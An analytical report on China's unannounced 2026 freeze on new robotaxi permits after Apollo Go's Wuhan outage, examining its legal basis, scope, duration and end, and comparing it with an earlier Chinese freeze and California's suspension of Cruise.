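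Permit records would be a better test of whether the freeze came from higher authorities or from local caution. The 2021 draft requires local authorities to publish the permits they issue and report them to the ministries every June and December. If the final rules kept that requirement and the lists give dates, anyone could compare when each city stopped issuing permits. If every city stopped in the same week, that would point strongly to an instruction from higher authorities. Local caution would look more likely if cities stopped weeks apart or some never stopped.

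The freeze was most likely an internal instruction, probably oral, that local offices carried out by leaving applications undecided. This is an inference from the breadth of the reported freeze, the lack of any known document, and how easily a city office can delay a decision. A single refusal letter citing an order could overturn it.

### What a company waiting for a permit could do

Article 5 of China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, requires officials to publish the rules on permits and bars them from relying on unpublished ones. Article 38 requires them to put a refusal in writing, give reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge it. If the law covers robotaxi permits, an unpublished freeze would be hard to reconcile with either article.

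It is uncertain whether China's Administrative Licensing Law covers the cities' robotaxi permits. The law applies when an authority examines an application and then allows the applicant to do something, which fairly describes what the cities do. But Articles 14 to 17 also limit what can create a permit requirement. National laws, State Council regulations and local legislation can, but an ordinary ministry notice, such as the 2021 national rules, cannot.

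The 2021 draft used the term "approval", but in practice the cities used "confirmation" of a self-declaration, possibly to get around this problem. If a company declares that its cars are safe and the city confirms the declaration, officials can argue that they have not created a new permit. A company could answer that, whatever the step is called, its cars may not go on the road without it.

A company would have a stronger legal case in places with their own legislation. Shenzhen's regulation on intelligent connected vehicles itself requires the city's confirmation and the temporary plates. For Pudong, a district of Shanghai, the Shanghai People's Congress (2022) adopted provisions that cover driverless cars from road testing to commercial operation. A ministry official cannot repeal either one at a meeting. In a city with only detailed rules based on the ministries' notice, a company would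 first have to persuade a court that the confirmation counted as a permit under the law.

Suppose the law applies and a city accepted an application for 50 cars on 15 April, the day after the meeting. Under Article 42, a single authority would have 20 working days to decide, until mid-May, and its head could approve ten more. If several offices handled the application jointly, they would have 45 working days, and the city's leadership could approve another 15, which would move the deadline to mid-July. Time needed for tests and expert reviews does not count toward these limits, as long as the authority tells the applicant how long they will take.

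A city could therefore have left that application undecided for nearly all of the reported freeze without missing a legal deadline, though it would have had to tell the company why it was extending the period. In Shenzhen, the company could have complained sooner, because the city's draft rules set a limit of 20 working days for decisions on road testing.

Under Article 50, if a company applies to renew a permit in good time and the authority has not decided by the expiry date, the law treats the permit as renewed. The authority's failure to respond could therefore protect a company that already holds a permit in a city, even though it blocks one applying for its first. A company renewing its permit would still need new temporary number plates from the police, because those expire too.

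A company whose application is refused, or not answered within the legal period, can ask for administrative reconsideration, usually by the government above the office concerned, or go to court. If the city based the freeze on a written document, the company can ask the court to review that document along with the refusal, under Article 53 of the Administrative Litigation Law. If a ministry official gave the instruction by telephone, the company has no document to put before the court and may be unable to prove that the call took place.

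Chinese courts normally decline to review instructions from one authority to another because they treat such instructions as internal. They make an exception when an instruction takes direct effect outside the government, which Chinese lawyers call externalisation (外化). The Supreme People's Court endorsed this exception in Guiding Case No. 22, published in 2013. A county government had approved a land bureau's proposal to take back land-use rights, and the bureau acted on the approval without issuing its own decision to the people affected. The court held that those people could sue over the approval itself.

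A robotaxi company could try the same argument if a city refused its 50 cars and named the ministries' instruction as the reason. If the city said only that the application was still under review, the company would have a better case against the city for delay than against the ministries for the freeze. It would also be suing the offices whose approval it needs for its next cars and every later renewal.

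## What did the freeze stop, and what kept running?

According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the freeze stopped companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new test projects or entering new cities. The company in the earlier example could not have added its 50 cars in Shanghai or started its service in Shenzhen. The freeze covered only permits for L4 cars. The sources mentioned only one existing service that was halted, Apollo Go's in Wuhan.

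Baidu's shares fell as much as 3.9% in Hong Kong on the day of the report, and Pony.ai's and WeRide's each lost around 2%.

### What the list covers

Tony Han of WeRide confirmed on the record one of the three items, that companies could not add cars. He told analysts on 13 May that officials had "halted the new approvals for the added autonomous driving vehicles", according to WeRide's transcript. He did not mention test projects or new cities, so the evidence for those two items is weaker.

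Bloomberg's list includes "a new test project", which Reuters paraphrased as "new pilot projects" in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. A pilot could include public trial rides as well as tests, but the different wording isn't evidence of a wider freeze because Reuters had no sources of its own.

Looser summaries also mention "new operators" and "new test zones", but Bloomberg's report contains neither phrase. The listed restrictions would block new operators in practice, because a company new to robotaxis has to begin with a test project. They would not necessarily block new test zones, because a city can open more roads for testing without giving any company a permit. Chongqing's motorway rules of 6 May suggest that at least one city was still preparing for later tests.

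*China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (Smy, 2026), on the Australian site CarExpert, made two other claims that went beyond what Bloomberg's sources said. It reported that China had suspended Apollo Go, without limiting this to Wuhan, and that operators could not expand until officials had fully analysed the incident.

None of these accounts explains which of the four permit stages the freeze affected, so its effect on cars that were partway through is unclear. A car that had finished its road tests by mid-April would still have needed a further confirmation and new plates before it could carry passengers. If cities stopped issuing those, the car could have stayed on the road with test staff on board but earned nothing. EVMagz's report that many newly added cars still could not take passengers is consistent with this.

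Bloomberg's list does not mention renewals either. If permits last 18 months, the limit in Xiamen's draft, and expire at an even rate, about one in six comes up for renewal every three months. If cities had refused to renew them, Pony.ai and WeRide would have had to start taking cars off the road within weeks, and neither company reported doing so. Cities probably kept renewing permits.

It is also unclear whether the freeze covered L4 vehicles other than taxis. Bloomberg referred to permits for "autonomous vehicles" in general, but its sources mostly described effects on robotaxis. Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, said in the *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* on 26 May that the company had begun talking to regulators about permits for a driverless light truck. He expected the trucks to start operating at scale in early 2027 and did not mention a halt.

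### Cars already in service

No account cites an order allowing existing fleets to continue. They hardly needed one, since a permit stays valid until it expires or a city suspends or revokes it. The first evidence that cars outside Wuhan kept running came from statements Pony.ai and WeRide gave reporters on 29 April. WeRide also said its Chinese services covered more than 1,000 square kilometres, The Standard reported. Two weeks later, Han told analysts that WeRide's current cars were still operating and that orders were increasing.

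Pony.ai's results provide better evidence than these assurances. *PONY AI Inc. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) reports that average weekly paid orders in the four weeks to 24 May were 119% higher than in January. Robotaxi revenue then rose about 41%, from $8.6 million in the first quarter to $12.1 million in the second (*Unaudited Financial Results for the Second Quarter*, 2026). That revenue includes money from abroad and from partners that deploy Pony.ai's cars. But Peng called China the company's primary growth engine, and revenue probably could not have grown this fast if its Chinese cars had stopped.

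At least one local government was also still encouraging people to use robotaxis. Pony.ai's technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said on the May call that the government had recommended its cars as a way for crowds to get home from a series of concerts in Guangzhou earlier that month. This is the company's own account, but the concerts were public and officials there could easily have contradicted it. Officials who had doubts about the cars already on the road would probably not have recommended them to tens of thousands of people.

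There is less evidence about Apollo Go outside Wuhan. According to 虎嗅网, Baidu reported that its driverless orders in Shenzhen grew about 170% from the second quarter to the third. Apollo Go must therefore have carried passengers in Shenzhen at some point between April and June, so the service probably did not halt everywhere, although Smy's wording implies that it did.

### Fleets that grew anyway

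If companies could not add cars, their fleets should have stopped growing. The published totals went up instead.

WeRide had about 1,000 robotaxis in China on 30 April, according to its first-quarter results, *WRD 3.0 Becomes China’s First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026). It had about 800 in late March, and Pony.ai added about 250 cars in the two months to 24 May, according to the AI-generated digest beside Caixin's article of 28 May. The digest's figures need some caution because it gives the wrong year for Pony.ai's total in one place, but the companies' own releases confirm the later number for each company.

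Baidu does not disclose its fleet size, so the closest substitute is the number of cities where Apollo Go operates. DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, includes that number in its summaries of Baidu's results.

| Company | Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide | Late March | About 800 cars | China only |
| WeRide | 30 April | About 1,000 cars | China only; about 300 more were abroad |
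| Pony.ai | 24 May | 1,776 cars | Cars "produced" |
| Pony.ai | 30 June | 1,975 cars | Global fleet |
| Apollo Go | Results of 18 May | 27 cities | Worldwide, at any stage from testing to paid rides |
| Apollo Go | Results of 18 August | 28 cities | The same |

A company's fleet total can rise even if no Chinese city issues a permit, because some of the cars may be abroad, where Chinese permits are not needed. Almost a quarter of WeRide's 1,300 robotaxis were outside China at the end of April. By late May, Pony.ai had opened services to the public in Croatia, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea and was starting driverless operations in Dubai, but it did not report how many of its cars were in China.

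A fleet total may also include cars that have been built but have no permit. In its May results, Pony.ai reported that its fleet had "exceeded 1,700 units". It explained in a footnote that it had produced 1,776 vehicles by 24 May, a count that would include any still waiting for plates.

Finally, cities may have approved some of the cars before the freeze, which is the simplest explanation for WeRide's extra 200 cars. About half of the period between late March and 30 April fell before the 14 April meeting, and cars that received permits in March could have joined the service at any point in April. WeRide's fleet could therefore have grown even if new permits stopped completely in mid-April.

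Suppose a company had 1,000 cars with Chinese permits on 14 April and its factory kept delivering 100 a month. By the end of June it would have about 1,250 cars. If it had shipped 50 of the new cars abroad, the other 200 would be in China without permission to carry passengers. The company could truthfully report that its fleet had grown by a quarter during the freeze, even though it still had 1,000 cars in service in China.

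Pony.ai's figures are harder to explain this way than WeRide's, because its latest increase falls entirely within the reported freeze. Its total rose by 199 cars between 24 May and 30 June. Few of these are likely to have been approved before mid-April, since Pony.ai would have had to obtain the permits well before it built the cars. If the June figure counts production, as the May one does, the rise mostly reflects factory output.

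In results published on 18 August, however, Pony.ai reported that all of its seventh-generation robotaxis, including the models built with its three carmaking partners, were "in daily service". Taken literally, this means that no car of that generation was waiting for a permit. But it may mean only that all three models were in use, and permits had begun to return by that date. Without a separate figure for cars carrying passengers in China, it is impossible to tell how many of the 199 joined the Chinese service before July.

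Most of the increase probably came from cars abroad and cars built ahead of their permits. Caixin's reporting supports this. In May it described companies "aggressively expanding" their fleets, but Huxiu (虎嗅网), drawing on Caixin's coverage in November, wrote that several robotaxi companies had expanded more slowly after the outage. Both can be true if companies kept buying cars but had to wait longer to use them.

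### Targets the companies kept

Both companies also kept their expansion plans for the year. On 13 May, WeRide repeated its target of 2,600 robotaxis worldwide by the end of 2026, twice the number it had in April. In May, Pony.ai raised its target to more than 3,500, and it kept that target in August. Its finance chief attributed the increase to strong orders and partners' interest in deploying its cars.

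The targets imply that neither company expected a long freeze, but they are weak evidence that Chinese cities were issuing permits. Both targets are worldwide totals, so either company could offset part of a shortfall in China by sending more cars abroad. WeRide planned to have at least 1,200 robotaxis in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh by 2027, and by August Pony.ai had a contract with Uber to deploy more than 2,000 in Europe.

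A UBS analyst raised this possibility on WeRide's call, asking how the company would balance China against foreign markets now that Chinese permits faced tighter scrutiny. Jennifer Li, the finance chief, said some foreign markets offered "a clearer and faster path" to attractive returns, partly because of favourable regulation. She added that China remained a key long-term market, and did not say that WeRide was moving cars abroad because of the freeze.

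Pony.ai still needed to add more than 1,500 cars in the second half of the year, or about 250 a month. In the last weeks of June, its total had been growing by roughly 160 a month, even counting cars abroad.

### New districts, but which new cities?

Companies also expanded their service in cities where they already operated. Pony.ai said in May that it had expanded in Guangzhou from the outer districts of Nansha and Panyu into Haizhu, a central district. WeRide's service area there had grown by 97% since the end of 2025 and covered more downtown districts. By mid-August, Pony.ai had added more than 300 square kilometres in Guangzhou since the start of the year. The districts it listed then included Tianhe and Huangpu, which Peng had not named in May.

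Bloomberg's sources did not list new districts among what the freeze blocked. Under rules like Shenzhen's, however, a company may drive only on the roads in its declaration, so a move into a new district normally needs the city's agreement. If Guangzhou approved any of these districts between mid-April and early July, it was still granting some form of permit. The companies did not give approval dates, and Guangzhou could have approved Haizhu before the Wuhan outage.

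Officials might reasonably have treated the two requests differently, because spreading an existing fleet over a larger area adds no cars and leaves fewer on any one road. But it also brings them onto busier streets, and in Haizhu they serve a convention complex and one of the city's main tourist sights. A city worried about stalled cars in heavy traffic would have had good reason to hold back approval for a wider area too.

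The freeze may have delayed expansion into new cities. In April, Pony.ai was preparing to enter Changsha and Hangzhou. Its chief executive and finance chief discussed growth in Guangzhou and Shenzhen at length on the May call, and the company did so again in its August results, but it did not report a launch in Changsha or Hangzhou either time. A company would normally tell its investors if it had opened in a new Chinese city. But the two launches may have been planned for later in the year anyway, so the evidence is only suggestive. WeRide planned to enter one more of China's largest cities in 2026 but did not give a month.

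Apollo Go's city count is even less informative because it is worldwide. It rose from 22 in mid-January to 27 in the results of 18 May, then by only one in the next three months. Many of the additions may have been foreign, so the slower growth doesn't necessarily mean that expansion slowed in China. The July column on 新浪网 lists Dubai, Abu Dhabi, London, St. Gallen and Seoul among the cities Apollo Go had entered.

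### XPeng and other newcomers

The 新浪网 column argued that the industry had sped up in the months after the outage, despite the freeze, and its main example was the carmaker XPeng. The freeze should have been hardest on companies that had not yet started, because they had no existing service to fall back on and needed a new permit for every step towards one.

XPeng announced its robotaxi project in November 2025. According to 新浪网's July column, it began regular road tests in January 2026, its first production car left the assembly line on 18 May, and its chairman, He Xiaopeng, took the first ride of the internal trial on 9 July. The company planned to release three robotaxi models during the year.

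Little of this depended on a permit issued during the freeze. XPeng was already testing on public roads before the outage, and it could build cars without a transport bureau's approval. It is less clear whether the internal trial needed a new permit, because under rules like Shanghai's only trained test staff may ride in a car during road testing. But a company that already had a testing permit could have run such a trial with its own trained employees. XPeng did not yet have permission to carry paying passengers, which it announced on 26 October, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

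The freeze therefore probably delayed XPeng little, because permits were about to return by the time it was ready for its first staff ride. A company that had finished its tests in April and was waiting to open to the public would have lost up to three months, and one that had wanted to begin testing in May would have been unable to start.

The column's other examples have the same weakness. Geely, another carmaker, showed a purpose-built robotaxi called the Eva Cab at the Beijing motor show, but displaying a prototype doesn't require a road permit. Apollo Go's progress in Abu Dhabi and Switzerland depended on foreign regulators. These examples show that companies still expected to build large robotaxi businesses, but they don't show whether Chinese cities were letting them add cars.

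A permit dated between mid-April and early July would be much better evidence that the freeze was partial. Neither Pony.ai's results nor WeRide's first-quarter results include a new Chinese permit dated to that period. However, companies do not report every approval, and a city could have issued a permit to a smaller operator.

The nearest candidate is Momenta's permit to test in Shenzhen. Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) reports that the company announced on 21 July that it had "recently" obtained the permit. If the city's transport bureau took the full 20 working days that its draft rules allow, and Momenta announced the result at once, the company applied in late June, when the freeze was still reportedly in force. Shenzhen would then have been at least accepting applications from newcomers before permits resumed. The bureau may also have confirmed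 the permit some weeks before the announcement, in which case the approval itself would have come during the freeze.

CaoCao, a ride-hailing company that Geely helped to start, is a similar case. It began testing in Hangzhou without a safety operator on board on 27 July (Monika, 2026, *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads*). It must have had the city's permission by then, but the test date doesn't show when the city gave it. The dates on the two cities' approvals would show whether either company got its permit while others were still waiting.

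## How long did the freeze last, and how did it end?

The freeze lasted about three months, most likely from mid-April 2026 to some time between late June and 21 July. The ministries and cities do not appear to have published its start or end date, so any estimate must rely on events whose dates are public.

### When it began

The freeze could have started as early as 1 April, the morning after the outage, when city officials first had a reason to hold back approvals. It could have started as late as 29 April, when Bloomberg reported that it was already in effect. The 14 April meeting falls near the middle of that range.

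The meeting is the most likely occasion for the instruction to halt permits. It was the only time that month the ministries are known to have addressed local authorities across the country, and Bloomberg's sources described the halt alongside the self-inspection that the meeting started. The instruction could also have gone out earlier, at the reported meeting with eight companies, or in the two weeks after 14 April.

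When the news broke, Hart (2026) noted in *China suspends autonomous vehicle permits baidu chaos* that it was unclear when officials would issue permits again. Accounts that trace back to Nikkei Asia gave the end of May as the date, but that slipped, as Caixin was still writing about a regulatory pause on 28 May.

### The return of permits

Bloomberg reported on 24 July that China had started issuing robotaxi permits again. The Malaysian newspaper The Star carried the story as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. Bloomberg's sources, again unnamed "people familiar with the matter", said that an industry-wide review had finished in late June and that permits were returning gradually in some cities. The industry ministry did not answer faxed questions, and neither Baidu nor Pony.ai responded. WeRide welcomed a "clear, stable and predictable regulatory environment" without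 confirming or denying the report.

The July report is better supported than the April one because readers could check part of it. Bloomberg named Momenta as one of the first companies to get a permit, for trials in Shenzhen, and Momenta had announced that permit three days earlier. The announcement, relayed in 每日经济新闻's *Momenta Robotaxi获得深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试许可* (2026), gives no exact date for the permit, so Shenzhen granted it on 21 July at the latest. The unnamed sources are the only evidence for when the review ended and for the claim that this permit was among the first since April.

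The freeze may have outlasted the review, since a city cleared in late June still had applications to examine. Companies may also have waited for the review to end after finishing their own part. Pony.ai said it had finished its evaluations by 26 May, about a month before the review ended.

### Counting the days

From 14 April to 21 July is 98 days, and counting from 29 April gives 83. The table shows the other combinations of start and end dates, with 30 June as the latest day the review could have ended.

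| Start | To 30 June (review over) | To 21 July (Momenta's announcement) | To 24 July (Bloomberg's report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April (morning after the outage) | 90 days | 111 days | 114 days |
| 14 April (ministries' meeting) | 77 days | 98 days | 101 days |
| 29 April (Bloomberg's first report) | 62 days | 83 days | 86 days |

The figures in the last column are too high, since Momenta already had its permit by 21 July. The 21 July figures are maximums for each starting date, because Shenzhen may have granted the permit well before Momenta announced it. "Late June" could mean as early as 21 June, which would take nine days off each figure in the first column.

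The freeze therefore lasted at least 53 days and at most 111, if Bloomberg's sources were right about the review. If it began on 14 April, the most likely date, the range narrows to between 68 and 98 days. These figures count the days until the first new permits, so a company in a city that resumed later would have waited longer.

### A possible exception in Wuxi

Momenta may have received an earlier permit, which would complicate this count. On 2 June, Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Secures Advanced Autonomous Driving Permit in Wuxi, Accelerating Global Rollout* (2026) reported that the company had obtained a permit for road testing and demonstration application in Wuxi, a city near Suzhou. The next day, 新华网's *Momenta高阶自动驾驶道路测试与示范应用许可落地新城市 今年将落地全球多个城市* (2026), on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, said Momenta had received it "the other day" (日前). If that is right, Wuxi issued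 an L4 permit about seven weeks after the 14 April meeting.

But both reports add that Momenta had been testing in Wuxi since January, and a company needs a permit before its first test on a public road. Internet Info Agency gives the year as 2024, evidently by mistake, because it also describes software that Momenta released in 2026. Gasgoo's *Momenta Secures Permit for High-Level Autonomous Driving Demonstration in Another New City!* also says the tests began in January. The clearest account is *Momenta Robotaxi获深圳智能网联汽车道路测试许可* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, which reports that Momenta obtained the Wuxi permit in January 2026 and then began testing.

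The June reports could still be right about part of the permit, which covers road testing and demonstration application, stages that companies normally reach in that order. Wuxi could have approved road testing in January and demonstration application in May, once Momenta's cars had driven the required distance. IT之家 wrote seven weeks after the first reports and may have treated the two approvals as one.

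Wuxi more likely granted the whole permit in January, because IT之家 is the only source that explicitly states when it was granted. Even if Wuxi approved the second stage in May, that would be an exception during the freeze rather than the end of it, since Bloomberg's sources said permits generally resumed after the review. Momenta's Shenzhen permit therefore remains the first clear sign that cities had resumed issuing permits.

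### Why Shenzhen came early

On 25 May, during the freeze, Shenzhen passed the first major revision of its regulation on intelligent connected vehicles. The regulation was China's earliest local law on self-driving cars, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026), and the revised version took effect on 1 July. Bloomberg reported that the city revised it to explore opening all of Shenzhen to robotaxis and to make it easier for companies to enter.

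The city also revised its more detailed rules for road testing and demonstration application. Gasgoo linked Momenta's permit to those rules and to the city's support for driverless testing.

Shenzhen had publicly committed to more robotaxis before the national review ended, and it had set a date for the new regulation to take effect. Momenta could have applied on that date, leaving the transport bureau up to 15 working days to decide by 21 July.

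The best explanation for Shenzhen's quick move is that the end of the review removed an obstacle and the city had less left to decide than others. The revised regulation explains why Shenzhen wanted to move quickly, but not why it could. The review ended in late June, at most about ten days before the revision took effect on 1 July. Shenzhen might have issued the permit in July even under the old regulation, and it might have had to wait under the new one if the review had continued.

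Momenta's permit was also limited to road testing, the stage before a company carries passengers. A city could approve that with much less risk than adding 50 cars to a fleet already carrying passengers. Shenzhen had reopened the first stage to a newcomer, but Apollo Go and Pony.ai may still have been unable to add cars there. Bloomberg gave no example of a company that had been allowed to enlarge an existing fleet.

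### Permits from July to December

Companies announced several more approvals over the following months. The table shows when each approval was announced or first reported, except for CaoCao, where it shows the day testing began, and Pony.ai, where it shows the day the company received its permits.

| Date (2026) | Company and city | What the permit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Momenta, Shenzhen | Road testing |
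| 27 July | CaoCao, Hangzhou | Road testing with no safety operator on board |
| 27 August | XPeng, Guangzhou | Road testing with nobody in the driver's seat |
| 26 October | XPeng, Guangzhou | Demonstration operation, with paying passengers |
| 30 November | Pony.ai, Changsha | Road testing |
| 4 December | Momenta, Changsha | Road testing |

XPeng moved through the permit stages before and after the freeze. It already had a permit for ordinary road tests in Guangzhou on 2 March, according to Caixin Global's *XPeng Wins Permit for Robotaxi Tests as CEO Sees Full Autonomy* (2026). On 27 August it announced permission to test without a safety operator in the driver's seat on three classes of the city's test roads (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Permission for demonstration operation throughout Guangzhou followed on 26 October, according to 界面新闻's news round-up *汽车早报｜小鹏Robotaxi获批L4级自动驾驶示范运营资质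 大众中国获L3级自动驾驶道路测试牌照* (2026).

The first two announcements were 178 days apart, and the last two were 60 days apart. The freeze fell within the 178-day gap and may have lengthened it. But XPeng had no production robotaxis yet when the freeze began, so it may not have been ready for the next permit much sooner.

The October permit is the best evidence that the freeze was over in Guangzhou. The city was unlikely to let a new operator charge fares across its whole area if it was still worried about adding robotaxis. China Economic Review describes this stage as the last major test before full commercial approval. It also reports that Volkswagen's joint venture in Hefei announced a permit the same day, but that permit was for Level 3 testing, which the reported freeze did not cover.

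### Pony.ai's wait in Changsha

On 29 April, the day Bloomberg reported the freeze, Pony.ai told Reuters that its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were on schedule. The company received its first permits for road tests in Changsha 215 days later, on 30 November, according to *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha* (Monika, 2026).

At most, the freeze accounts for less than half of the 215-day wait, because 129 of those days came after Bloomberg reported on 24 July that permits were returning. Changsha may have resumed issuing permits later than other cities, but Pony.ai never published its schedule, and a company can prepare for a city for many months before it applies. Pony.ai may even have planned to get the permit in late November.

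Another possible explanation for the date is that Changsha held the plates for the launch of a research project. *小马智行获颁长沙自动驾驶汽车测试号牌* (2026), from the technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体), reports that the city gave Pony.ai its test plates at a ceremony that also launched a national project on linking cars with roadside equipment and cloud computing. Pony.ai plans to study with its partners in Changsha how roadside data could help its cars perceive and decide.

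Momenta got Changsha plates at about the same time, according to a local newspaper report of 4 December (毛, 2026, *Momenta获颁长沙自动驾驶汽车测试号牌，Robotaxi版图再添一城*). By then Pony.ai had also started putting robotaxis in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin, a district of Zhuhai. In Changsha it still has to complete its road tests before it can carry passengers.

### The Wuhan shutdown

Apollo Go's existing service in Wuhan probably shut down before the freeze began, and it was still suspended when the freeze ended. Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders throughout the city.

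The cars were still missing from Wuhan's streets in late June. 王 wrote on 26 June that a resident had found rows of them under sunshades in an out-of-the-way car park. The app still listed Wuhan as an open city and let users choose a pickup point, but then showed no cars available.

The same column suggests that Apollo Go's halt extended well beyond Wuhan, the only city Bloomberg's sources mentioned. 王 wrote that the service had stopped for corrections in several places after the outage. Passengers in Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, began to notice occasional test cars in late May. The column lists Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen as having normal service again, and Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou and Jiaxing as still having none. It appeared 87 days after the outage, but its headline gives the figure as 60, so parts of this list may be some weeks older than the column.

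A company can restart a service on a permit it already holds, so these restarts do not show when the freeze on new permits ended. If Baidu's driverless service in Shenzhen was down for part of the second quarter, some of the 170% rise in its driverless orders there from the second quarter to the third was only recovery.

In early July, Wuhan residents began posting videos of moving Apollo Go cars, some with safety drivers inside, according to Bloomberg's July report. On 9 July, however, 凤凰网 wrote that most of the cars were still parked under covers. Both accounts can be true if Baidu had sent out a small part of the fleet for testing.

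The first reports of bookable rides came on 3 August, 124 days after the shutdown began. Users could call cars in the economic development zone and the districts of Caidian and Hanyang, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily reported in September that users had completed trips in the development zone. In Caidian, it reported, the app accepted orders but people waited a long time without getting a car. It described the reopened areas as suburban, away from the busiest roads and shopping districts. Apollo Go did not answer a Chinese news outlet that asked on 26 August whether it had resumed service.

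### What the city said in November

An official answer in November seems to contradict these reports. A Wuhan authority told a resident that Apollo Go was running road tests in the economic development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial pilot operations. 虎嗅网 relayed the answer on 27 November but also wrote that service had gradually resumed in some areas, without explaining how both could be true.

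Passengers reported completing trips in the development zone in August, but road testing normally excludes passengers. Either the August rides took place under some other permission, or Apollo Go had stopped offering them by November.

The August rides may have been trials and not a commercial service. The app could take bookings for free or limited trips while the city still regarded the commercial service as suspended. Neither 凤凰网科技 nor FintecDaily mentions what the passengers paid, if anything. On 18 August, Apollo Go updated its user terms to warn that the technology was still being tested and validated. The warning would suit a trial, but it is weak evidence because the terms of a full commercial service might include it too.

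Apollo Go may instead have restarted a paid service in August and then withdrawn it. None of these reports describes a second halt, though the first restart was so quiet that outsiders learned of it from passengers. Or the authority may have described only the cars still under test and left out a small service running alongside them.

The trial-ride explanation fits best because the passengers and the authority could then both be right. The authority's answer is better evidence of the service's official status than the passengers' accounts, which are better evidence that some cars were carrying people. Baidu's third-quarter results, reported on 16 November, also support this explanation, because they left Wuhan out of the company's account of robotaxi progress. Apollo Go's full commercial service in Wuhan had still not returned by then, 229 days after the shutdown began.

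## How does it compare with China's earlier freeze and California's suspensions?

According to Bloomberg, the 2026 freeze was at least the second time Chinese regulators had paused new permits because of an incident involving Baidu. The first pause was over concerns about taxi drivers' jobs. In two cases, California's regulator instead restricted a single company and stated its reasons. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 and barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026.

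### The freeze of 2024–25

In the summer of 2024, Apollo Go began offering driverless rides across most of Wuhan, and drivers there feared for their income. Fortune (2024) reported that the city had an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers. Robotaxis were still a small fraction of the city's cabs, but some ride-hailing drivers had started driving only after losing other jobs.

Bloomberg briefly reported in April 2026 that, after protests in Wuhan, regulators froze approvals in late 2024 for several months to calm the public, and that permits resumed only in early 2025. Bloomberg cited neither its unnamed sources nor a document for this, and did not say which authority froze the approvals or in which cities.

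The closest thing to a report from the time comes from Caixin. On 4 January 2025, Zhai (2025) wrote in *Can Driverless Taxis Ensure Safety and Punctuality?* that the policy "green light" for self-driving was on again. Wuhan had announced on 30 December that provincial legislators had approved its law to promote self-driving cars, and Beijing's legislature passed its own law a day later. A longer version, *Policy Cooling Period Ends as Robotaxis Set for Public Testing* (Zhai, 2025), has an AI-generated digest beside it that describes the end of a "policy cooling-off period" of nearly half a year. According to the digest, the public argument over Apollo Go had slowed new policies in Beijing and Guangzhou and delayed plans for self-driving shuttle routes in major cities.

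Caixin and Bloomberg imply different starting dates for the earlier slowdown. Caixin's figure of half a year, counted back from 30 December, puts the start around early July 2024, when Shanghai was still issuing permits. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai issues first license plates for driverless vehicles* (2024), dated 9 July, reports that four companies had received the city's first permits for driverless demonstration application. Bloomberg's "late 2024" suggests October or later. Both could be right if officials became cautious about new policies in July and stopped approving permits in the autumn.

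The end is easier to date. On 30 December, the car brand IM Motors announced that it had obtained a permit for L4 road tests, so at least one authority had granted a permit by then. Bloomberg's "early 2025" may refer to when permits resumed more generally.

It is unclear how much the earlier freeze stopped. Baidu met its target of 1,000 cars in Wuhan by the end of 2024, although the protests had started there. It may have obtained the permits before the freeze, or Wuhan may have kept approving cars while other cities held back.

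### Do two freezes make a habit?

Chinese officials do not appear to have announced the start or end of either permit halt. Companies' announcements of new permits were among the first public signs that approvals had resumed. The two cases are also linked through IM Motors, which was developing its L4 cars with Momenta, the company whose Shenzhen permit in July 2026 was the first clear sign that the later freeze had eased.

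The official response was more visible in 2026 than in 2024. The three ministries published an account of the 14 April meeting, and local authorities had a self-inspection to complete, which could end the freeze. No comparable review was reported in 2024. That year's cooling-off period lasted up to six months and ended as Wuhan and Beijing completed new laws, while the 2026 freeze lasted about three months. The first freeze may have taken longer to end because an inspection can address concerns about safety but not taxi drivers' worries about future income.

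Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since Bloomberg is the main source for the claim that permits were halted in both. Outsiders may also miss some freezes that are not announced. Bad news about robotaxis has not always led to a freeze. No national halt was reported after the December 2025 accident in Zhuzhou, for example. Both known freezes followed wide public attention to Apollo Go in Wuhan. A robotaxi company planning to expand in China would still be prudent to allow for an unannounced delay of three to six months.

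### Cruise, October 2023

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing self-driving cars and for "deployment", which means offering them to the public. The DMV's order of 24 October 2023 describes the crash that led the agency to act against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary (California DMV, 2023).

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a vehicle hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, moving about 20 feet (six metres) and reaching 7 mph (11 km/h). When Cruise met officials the next day, it showed them a video that ended at the first stop. According to the DMV, Cruise did not disclose that the robotaxi had moved again. The DMV learned of this from another government agency and received the full footage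 on 13 October. Cruise told the press that it had shared the material promptly.

The DMV suspended both Cruise's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing, with immediate effect. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), published the same day, lists four legal grounds:

- the cars were not safe for the public's operation;
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information;
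- an act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public;
- safety on public roads required an immediate suspension.

The suspension had no set length. To resume driverless testing, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. It could demand a hearing within 60 days, but requesting one would not lift the suspension. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board.

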